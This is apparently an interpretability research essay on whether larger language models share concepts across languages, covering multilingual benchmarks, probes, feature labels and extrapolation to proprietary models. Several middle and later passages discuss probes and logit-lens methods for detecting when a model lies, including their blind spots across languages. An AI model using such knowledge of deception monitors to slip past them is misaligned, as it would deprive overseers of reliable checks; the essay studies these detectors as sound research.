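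The smaller of these models had nearly 9,000 training tokens for every parameter, so it should have been under heavy pressure to save space. It could have merged the copies, since the penalty disappeared when both copies of each token started with the same vector. But training didn't merge them from an ordinary random start. This is strong evidence that limited capacity doesn't force a model to share representations, at least between two languages.

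The contrast with Fake-English may come from the training text. The small BERT was trained on text where every sentence appeared in both languages, and it scored much lower without this pairing. Howe and Wingate added similar pairs, in which the same passage appeared in two copies of the language. The pairs didn't help a model trained on two copies, but they helped one trained on eight once enough of the text was paired. At 1 billion parameters, the threshold was between a quarter and a half of the text. In the earlier study, ten equal copies of English also helped each other, while two did not. A shortage of space may therefore encourage sharing only when a model has many versions of the same thing to store.

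The constant penalty doesn't show whether sharing changes with size, because a larger model has room to represent the two languages separately, which should reduce the penalty even if it shares nothing. In the same paper, models of 87 to 620 million parameters trained on equal amounts of English and Chinese did only slightly better than models with a separate vocabulary for each language, which suggests little sharing early in training. But the larger models were increasingly undertrained, so the paper makes no claim about how sharing changes with scale.

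Other controlled experiments don't vary model size. *Double Trouble* (2026), for instance, compares English-only and bilingual models trained on the same amount of English, but all of them have 310 million parameters.

Testing these explanations requires models that differ in size but not in training data. Among released models, Llama-2 and BLOOM come closest, because each series was trained on essentially the same text at every size. Gemma 3 doesn't qualify, because its sizes were trained on different amounts of text. Researchers have compared noun alignment across the Llama-2 sizes, and neurons and attention heads across several BLOOM sizes, and found no consistent trend. No published study seems to have tested how shared concept features change across such a series.

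## Do larger models perform more evenly across languages?

Larger models in the same family usually keep more of their English performance in other languages, but the improvement depends on the task and how researchers measure it. In Gemma 3, English's lead on school maths shrinks from 25 points to 4 as the models grow, while obscure facts still transfer poorly at 27 billion parameters. Four studies from 2026 make comparisons like this, but they examine only the models' answers, so they test indirectly whether languages share internal representations.

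### What answers can and can't reveal

If a model stores a fact once for use in every language, it should be able to answer questions about that fact in every language. For example, if it learned from a German web page which country a radio station was in, it should also be able to name that country in Korean.

If a model fails to recall a fact in Korean, that doesn't prove it stores the fact separately for each language. The model may have processed the question incorrectly, or it may have activated the right concept but had late-layer features too weak to produce the Korean word.

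Correct answers in both German and Korean are also ambiguous evidence of shared representations, because the model may have learned the fact twice, once from text in each language. Larger models learn more from the same text, so they could become more even across languages without sharing more between them. Models that reason in writing can also switch to English on their own. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* that two Gemini models wrote at least 95% of their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

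### Three measures of the same gap

Bajpai and colleagues compared the Gemma 3 sizes on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a set of 588 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects in 29 languages. The results for the smallest and largest models they tested show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in English | 16.9% | 45.8% |
| Average accuracy in other languages | 14.2% | 39.4% |
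| Absolute gap | 2.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Other languages as a share of English | 84% | 86% |
| Hardness-adjusted transfer (HAT) score | 58% | 77% |

The absolute gap more than doubles, the relative gap barely changes, and the HAT score improves considerably. The 1B model has a small absolute gap because it is weak in every language. With up to ten answers to choose from, guessing gets about 10% right, so its score has little room to fall when the language changes from English.

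To calculate the HAT score, the researchers asked each question ten times in each language. If s_i is the share of correct answers to question *i* in English and t_i is the average share in the other languages, then

transfer score = Σ s_i t_i ÷ Σ s_i

HAT score = Σ s_i t_i ÷ Σ s_i²

The transfer score is an older measure of how often correct answers carry over between languages, like Lim and colleagues' positive transfer. But it also rises when a model becomes more reliable in English. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, in both English and French. It performs equally well in the two languages, but its transfer score is only 50%, while its HAT score is 100%.

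Both scores compare languages question by question, which the absolute and relative gaps don't. Suppose that, out of four questions, a model always gets A and B right in English, and A and C right in French. Its accuracy is 50% in both languages, so there is no gap. But of the two questions it gets right in English, it gets only one right in French, so the HAT score is 50%. Lucky guesses produce this kind of mismatch, which is probably why the 1B model's HAT score is so far below its relative score of 84%.

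The HAT score is the most useful of these measures for studying shared knowledge because it matches questions across languages, and a shared fact should help with the same question in every language.

### Maths transfers better than facts

Bajpai and colleagues calculated HAT scores for Gemma 3 on two other tasks as well:

| Task | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 48% | 83% | 91% | 95% |
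| Academic multiple choice | 58% | 68% | 72% | 77% |
| Obscure facts | 48% | 56% | 64% | 64% |

The researchers say progress with size is slower than accuracy alone suggests. On obscure facts, accuracy outside the original language more than quadrupled, from 4.6% to 19.8%, while the HAT score rose by only a third. Much of the accuracy gain came from the larger models having learned more facts in the first place.

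Progress in maths was much faster. But the 27B model answers 97% of the English problems correctly, so they are too easy to reveal much about any remaining differences.

Size made even less difference in GPT-OSS, a pair of open models from OpenAI. On obscure facts, the HAT score was 80% for the 20B version and 82% for the 120B. The older transfer score rose from 54% to 61%, which alone would have suggested clear progress. The 20B model also did far better than the 27B Gemma, and the researchers conclude that training probably matters more than size.

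### Rare languages and distant languages

In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) studied which languages benefit most from larger models. They wrote 100 templates for school maths problems in 15 languages, had native speakers check the translations, and generated 20 versions of each problem with different names and numbers. Because the problems are new, a model can't simply remember the answers.

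In Gemma 3, English's lead over the average of the other languages fell from 38.6 points at 1B to 5.8 at 27B. In Qwen 2.5, it rose from 35.7 points at 0.5B to 39.0 at 1.5B, then fell to 6.8 at 72B. The early rise is another case where the result depends on the measure. The 0.5B model solved 39% of the problems in English and an average of 3% in the other languages, while the 1.5B model solved 56% and 17%. The other languages' average therefore rose from 8% of the English score to 30%, even though the absolute gap grew.

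The researchers then fitted a statistical model to the results from 46 versions of open models. It predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, log [p/(1 − p)], from the size of the model and the properties of the language. The disadvantage of languages with little text on the web was smaller in larger models. If a model with about 7 billion parameters solves 50% of the problems in one language, it would solve 68% in a language with about seven times as much web text. A model 3.6 times larger that solves 50% in the first language would solve only 62% in the second.

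Increasing model size did not reduce the disadvantage of languages whose grammar differs most from English. Tokenizers also tend to split text in these languages into more tokens, so tokenization may be part of the cause.

High scores in English could produce some of this narrowing, because a model near 100% has little room to improve. When the researchers included only models that scored below 90% in English, the effect of size on rare languages was about 30% weaker.

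If larger models share more concept representations between languages, they would perform more evenly, since a model trained on little Marathi text could use what it learned from English. But larger models might also perform more evenly because they learn more from the Marathi text they have.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also checked where solutions go wrong by looking for the numbers from the problem, the intermediate results and the final answer in each response. The advantage of languages with more web text more than doubled between the first of these stages and the last, so misreading the problem can't explain all of it. Some of the final gap comes from formatting, because the researchers counted answers they couldn't extract as wrong, and models put their answer in the requested format in 94.5% of German responses but only 77.1% of Marathi ones.

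### Exam questions and their English translations

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and had GPT-5.5 translate them into English. To study the effect of model size, they used only questions with the same answer everywhere, such as those on maths or physics. A model that does better on the English version probably has the knowledge but can't use it as well in the original language.

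English's lead on these questions is smaller in the larger model in four of the five families with more than one size in the main results:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 9.2 points (4B) | 4.0 points (27B) |
| Qwen3 | 9.6 points (8B) | 7.3 points (32B) |
| Llama 3.1 | 16.3 points (8B) | 10.1 points (70B) |
| Aya Expanse | 16.5 points (8B) | 13.0 points (32B) |
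| Apertus | 9.2 points (8B) | 9.2 points (70B) |

Yet Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of narrowing when they analysed the families together. Their best estimate is that the gap, measured in log-odds, shrinks by 0.08 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, but the credible interval runs from a widening of 0.21 to a narrowing of 0.45. At the ends of that interval, a tenfold increase in size would either widen the gap by more than half or close it completely. The result is inconclusive, and is not evidence that size has no effect.

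The analysis also included very small models, down to 270 million parameters. A model that guesses in both languages has no performance gap between them, so including these models could make the gap appear to grow with size at first and hide some of the later narrowing.

### A wider gap for agents

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim that larger models perform less evenly across languages. They translated tasks for AI agents, such as searching emails and arranging calendar events on a simulated phone, from English into ten languages and tested four Qwen-3.5 models. Three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

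| Total parameters | Used per token | English | Other languages | Absolute gap | Share of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B | 27B | 27.5% | 17.1% | 10.4 points | 62% |
| 35B | 3B | 17.8% | 9.7% | 8.1 points | 55% |
| 122B | 10B | 19.7% | 12.2% | 7.5 points | 62% |
| 397B | 17B | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.7 points | 60% |

Caciolai and colleagues list the models by average score and report that English's lead widens from 8.1 to 12.7 points. The gap doesn't grow steadily with either parameter count. The largest model has the widest gap, but relative to English, the other languages score slightly higher in it than in the 35B model. The result is compatible with growing internal sharing, because a model that improves by a similar proportion in every language gains the most points in English.

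For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers attribute about 55% of the gap between languages to the model, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the automatic grader. Some of the model's errors come from grammar rather than missing concepts. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian often leave out the articles and plurals that make an English instruction precise, so the agent sometimes takes more actions than the user wanted.

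Claude's gap between English and other languages is 14.0 points for a single attempt, 9.1 points when at least one of three attempts must succeed, and 17.5 points when all three must succeed. It can often complete a task in another language, but less reliably than in English.

### Facts that don't carry over

The results on obscure facts would be surprising if sharing were nearly complete. The questions about these facts come from ECLeKTic, a benchmark based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language. A model is less likely to have learned such facts separately in several languages, so it usually has to transfer them from one language to another.

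Gemma-3-27B has a HAT score of 64% on these facts and 95% on maths. The maths problems cover languages such as Swahili and Telugu, so a general weakness in reading and writing other languages is unlikely to explain the difference. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which had the highest score of the 20 models, reached only 85% on the facts. Lim and colleagues had also found that the consistency of answers across languages improved little with size in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

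Part of the problem may be that models fail to recognise names across scripts. Averaged over all 20 models, the HAT score for facts was 79% between languages with the same script and 62% between languages with different scripts. For maths, script made almost no difference. A model could store a fact once and still fail to retrieve it because the name in the question is written in an unfamiliar script.

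Written reasoning can help with retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a HAT score of 60% on the facts with reasoning off and 82% with it on. The model evidently stored many facts that it couldn't retrieve directly from a question in another language. It may store each fact once but have difficulty retrieving it, or it may store the fact in a form tied to one language and retrieve it by reasoning in English.

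Romanou and colleagues found that four commercial models answered questions about a particular region 4.3 to 9.7 points more accurately in the original language than in English translation. Weak knowledge of the original language can't explain this difference. Flawed translations probably account for some of it, since three of the four models also did better in the original language on questions with the same answer everywhere. Subtracting each model's difference on those questions leaves about 4 to 5 points. Either the translations lose more when a question involves local names and terms, or these models recall some facts more easily in the language they learned them in.

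## What would growing sharing mean for interpreting frontier models?

If larger models share more concept representations between languages, researchers could study a model in English and apply much of what they learn to other languages. The evidence partly supports this. Tools built on English text often work to some extent in other languages, and in the few tests that compare two model sizes, they mostly work better in the larger model. The support for extending findings from small open models to proprietary ones is much weaker, because outsiders can't check whether the two are alike in the relevant ways.

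### Would an analysis done in English cover other languages?

A common tool for finding a concept inside a model is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's latents:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is a latent, *w* is the direction the probe has learned, *b* sets the probe's threshold, and σ turns the result into a probability. If a concept lies along the same direction in every language, a probe trained on English should work in other languages without retraining.

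Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested this with grammar. They took 50,000 English sentences and made a damaged copy of each by inserting random tokens, deleting some, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained probes to tell the originals from the damaged copies, then applied them to sentences in six other languages that people had judged to be grammatical or not. The scores below are AUCs, the probability that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

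| Model | Swedish | Dutch | Italian | Russian | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Probes score higher on the larger model in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Their average score rises from 0.60 to 0.64 in Llama and from 0.63 to 0.71 in Gemma. When the researchers instead ranked sentences by the probability the model assigns them, the averages rose less, from 0.56 to 0.58 in Llama and from 0.57 to 0.58 in Gemma.

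The probes may also work better on English in the larger models, so better results on other languages would be evidence of more sharing only if they improved by more than the English results did. Even 0.71 is too low for a reliable detector. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well than those trained on English. Wang and colleagues think this could be due to the large share of English in the models' training data. If the models had a single representation of grammaticality, the language a probe was trained on should matter less.

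The toxicity features that the Qwen Team found in English also worked better in other languages in the larger of the two models.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports much higher scores for a probe that detects lies. Nyoma trained the probe on honest and deliberately false English answers about capital cities from Qwen2.5-1.5B. It then separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the other prompts.

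The model lied only because the prompt told it to, so the probe may detect an instruction to pretend. In a related test, Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse. Within a model family, the average AUC was 0.87, so the probes had learned more than the wording of one prompt. But the test across languages used a single small model, so it can't show whether the result depends on model size.

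Nyoma also tried using the direction to change the model's behaviour. Adding it to honest runs on eight facts never produced a plausible lie, and subtracting it from dishonest runs never restored the true answer. A probe can therefore work in several languages without identifying anything that controls the output, just as many shared features hardly affect the output.

A high AUC in another language doesn't mean that an English probe is ready for use there, either. If a latent is the sum of a concept and a language, as Schut and colleagues proposed, the probe calculates

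w · h + b = w · z_concept + w · u_language + b

The language term shifts every score in a language by the same amount. Suppose that honest answers score −2 in English and lies score +2, with a threshold of 0. If the language term for Korean is 3 lower than for English, honest Korean answers score −5 and lies −1. The AUC is still 1, because every lie scores higher than every honest answer, but the probe doesn't flag any of the Korean lies. Researchers could correct the shift, but they would still need some text in every language they wanted to cover.

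Tests on translated prompts can also be too easy, since people in another culture may phrase the same harmful request differently. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) therefore compares English prompts with literal translations and culturally adapted versions.

Feature labels have a similar problem, because labeling any feature that responds only to Russian would require Russian examples. In Karne's English–Russian study of Gemma-3-27B, the features active on a Russian sentence and those active on its English paraphrase had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.39. If both texts activate equally many features, about 56% of the features active on the Russian sentence are also active on the English one. The other 44% might be active on different English text, so labels written from English examples could still cover many of them.

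A label that correctly describes what activates a feature can also be wrong about what the feature does, since a shared feature may affect the output in one language but not another.

### Would features be easier to find, or harder to name?

Interpreting a model takes a lot of work, and sharing could reduce it. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits its method found, even for prompts of only tens of words. If a model has *C* concepts in *L* languages and shares a proportion *s* of them across all the languages, researchers have to name

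C × [s + (1 − s) × L]

features. For 1,000 concepts in ten languages, that is 10,000 features with no sharing and 1,000 with complete sharing. In between, the saving is smaller than it might seem. Doubling the shared proportion from 25% to 50% reduces the number only from 7,750 to 5,500, because the concepts that aren't shared still need ten features each. A larger model that also had 41% more concepts would need as many labels as before.

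Shared features might also be easier to find. If a concept comes up once in 10,000 tokens and the training text is split equally among ten languages, a shared feature for the concept is active on one token in 10,000, while a feature for the concept in only one language is active on one in 100,000. The dictionary therefore has ten times as many examples to learn the shared feature from.

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and a co-author of the Claude study, has long expected models to become easier to understand as they improve, up to a point. Evan Hubinger described this view in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). In this view, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are harder, because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and rely on confused substitutes. Still stronger models have clearer concepts. From around human level, the concepts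 stay clear but become increasingly alien to people.

A later discussion, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*, applies this idea to languages. GPT-2 might be too small to learn that "cheese" and "fromage" mean nearly the same thing, while a bigger model might represent both with one clear concept. On this view, growing sharing would suggest that a model was leaving the confused stage.

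In the same discussion, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, gave a reason for doubt. He said that single-layer language models are easier to interpret than large ones, whereas tiny image models are very hard to interpret. Olah replied that he had drawn the graph from a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017, and that people shouldn't take it too seriously. The examples behind it were image models. He thinks superposition matters most for language models. If so, clarity depends on how many features a model packs into the same space as well as on how good its concepts are.

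Sharing could also affect superposition. In the reply, Olah notes that features active only in very specific cases are ideal for superposition, because they rarely interfere with each other. A feature that serves ten languages is active more often than one that serves a single language, so it would interfere more if it overlapped with others. I conjecture that training might therefore give it a more distinct direction. A larger model could also use the space saved by sharing to store other rare features.

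A feature that is easy to find may still be hard to label. A few examples are enough to label a feature that responds only to the word "small", but a feature for opposites responds to varied text, so the person labelling it has to work out what the examples have in common. Lindsey and colleagues describe their short labels as very rough interpretations that miss considerable detail.

On the other hand, examples in several languages can make a label more precise. A feature that is active on "small" in English text could represent the spelling, the word or the size. If it is also active on "petit" and "小", it can't represent the spelling. Such a feature is also unlikely to be alien in Olah's sense, since speakers of many languages already have a word for the concept. Sharing between human languages would therefore make features easier to name overall, although it wouldn't help with concepts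 that no language has a word for.

### Would tools that read latents as words become less reliable?

The logit lens could become harder to use if concepts moved away from the tokens of any one language. Suppose a latent represents largeness and gives the same score to the word for "large" in each of 50 languages. If these words together have 90% of the probability, each has only 1.8%. An unrelated token with 5% would rank first, and a researcher looking at the top token would miss the concept. Adding up the probabilities of all 50 words would recover it, but the researcher would have to know which concept to look for.

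It isn't clear that larger models are moving toward a more even mix of languages in their middle layers. In larger Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, the logit lens showed less English in these layers but more of the prompt's own language. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for saying "large" often connect most strongly to English words. If other models are similar, researchers could keep seeing English words even as sharing grows.

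The method can also fail for reasons unrelated to language. Nyoma used it to test whether GPT-2, when it lies, first computes the true answer and then suppresses it. The method recovered the true answer from the intermediate layers in only 5% to 15% of cases. GPT-2 learned mainly from English text, so concepts shared between languages are unlikely to be the cause. A failure in a frontier model would therefore not be evidence that its concepts had become language-independent.

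In the smaller of two GPT-2 models, the top word at each layer didn't reveal the truth when the model lied, but it changed more often from layer to layer than when the model answered honestly. Counting these changes separated lies from honest answers with an AUC of 0.92.

If languages share more of their concept representations in larger models, it would be riskier to interpret a latent by its top word alone. Activation patching and sparse autoencoders would be less affected, because they don't depend on reading latents as words.

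### Would findings from small open models carry over to proprietary ones?

Researchers can examine every latent in an open model, but outsiders can usually see only a proprietary model's outputs. If models converge on the same language-independent concepts as they grow, a mechanism found in Gemma or Llama might also exist in Claude or GPT. But sharing concepts across languages within one model doesn't imply that different models have the same concepts. For example, two models could each represent "small" the same way in all their languages but use that representation differently.

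Even within one model, Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in certain contexts. They say they can't guarantee that it operates in others.

In one direct test of transfer between models, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one from the same series. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining the probes on the larger model's activations fixed this, so the larger model did contain the information, but the transferred probes couldn't detect it.

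Nyoma compared three families of small models, describing each latent by its similarity to the latents for 48 fixed prompts. This gives models of different widths a common set of coordinates. A lie-detecting probe trained on one family had an average AUC of 0.93 on the others. But when Nyoma padded the prompts to the same length, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, while transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The padding itself may have disturbed Phi-3, so it's unclear why the result didn't hold for all three families. The method also can't be checked on a model whose latents are secret.

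Extending a finding from a small model to a proprietary one assumes, among other things, that differences in architecture don't change the mechanism. Some design changes help substantially only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in one that uses 100,000 times as much computation. Developers would then have little reason to use the design in small models. A frontier model may contain components that the small model lacks, such as experts that specialise in particular languages.

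Another assumption is that the training data is similar enough. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, far below frontier scale, and they tested general benchmarks rather than multilingual ability. But if data matters this much, two models with the same design could still differ considerably. Developers' choices about which languages to include and their use of translated or synthetic text would add to the difference.

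Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, also complicates the extrapolation from small models to frontier models. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write out long reasoning, and the two Gemini models that Bajpai and colleagues examined wrote nearly all of their reasoning in English. If a model reasons in written English before answering a Korean question, some of the transfer between languages happens in the text it writes. A mechanism found in a small model that answers immediately might then play a much smaller role in a model that reasons first.

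Even if all these assumptions hold, a trend in small models may not continue in larger ones. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models transfer knowledge between languages better, but that the gains tend to shrink as models grow. Some of the Gemma 3 results also level off, and the models with 12 and 27 billion parameters score the same on transferring obscure facts. Extrapolating the early gains linearly would overestimate how much a frontier model shares between languages.

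### Is parameter count the right axis?

Frontier developers often don't publish parameter counts, so a trend with size would be hard to apply to their models. Size may also be a poor guide to what has changed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest 2026 models could still have used more.

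The limit on computation doesn't reveal a model's size. By a standard approximation, pretraining takes

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Training a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token on 16 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, as does training one that uses 200 billion on 80 trillion. Both would be under the limit, although the first model is five times the size of the second. According to Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so a newer model can match an older one with far fewer operations.

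On the capacity account, the number of parameters directly affects how much a model shares concepts across languages. But on the convergence account, better data or training methods could increase sharing without any change in size, which fits the greater overlap that Chen and colleagues found in newer models.

Two possible replacements for parameter count are pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training, and general capability. They can rank models differently. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a pretraining loss of 0.279 in Kaplan's data, while their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower capability score (137 against 149).

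GPT-4.5 might share more concepts across languages than o3 if sharing develops mainly in pretraining, but o3 might share more if sharing follows capability. Neither pretraining loss nor capability scores measure sharing, and loss also depends on the text used to calculate it. 机器之心 reports OpenAI's most recent figures as losses on the company's own code, which wouldn't show how well its models predict Swahili.

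Some developers have published work on cross-language features that outsiders can compare with results from open models. Google and the Qwen Team released feature dictionaries for their open models, so anyone can repeat and extend the tests on Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Anthropic's antonym experiment is direct evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model, has a mechanism similar to the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the experiment used a single prompt, so it can't show whether the mechanism has become more common as Anthropic's models have grown.
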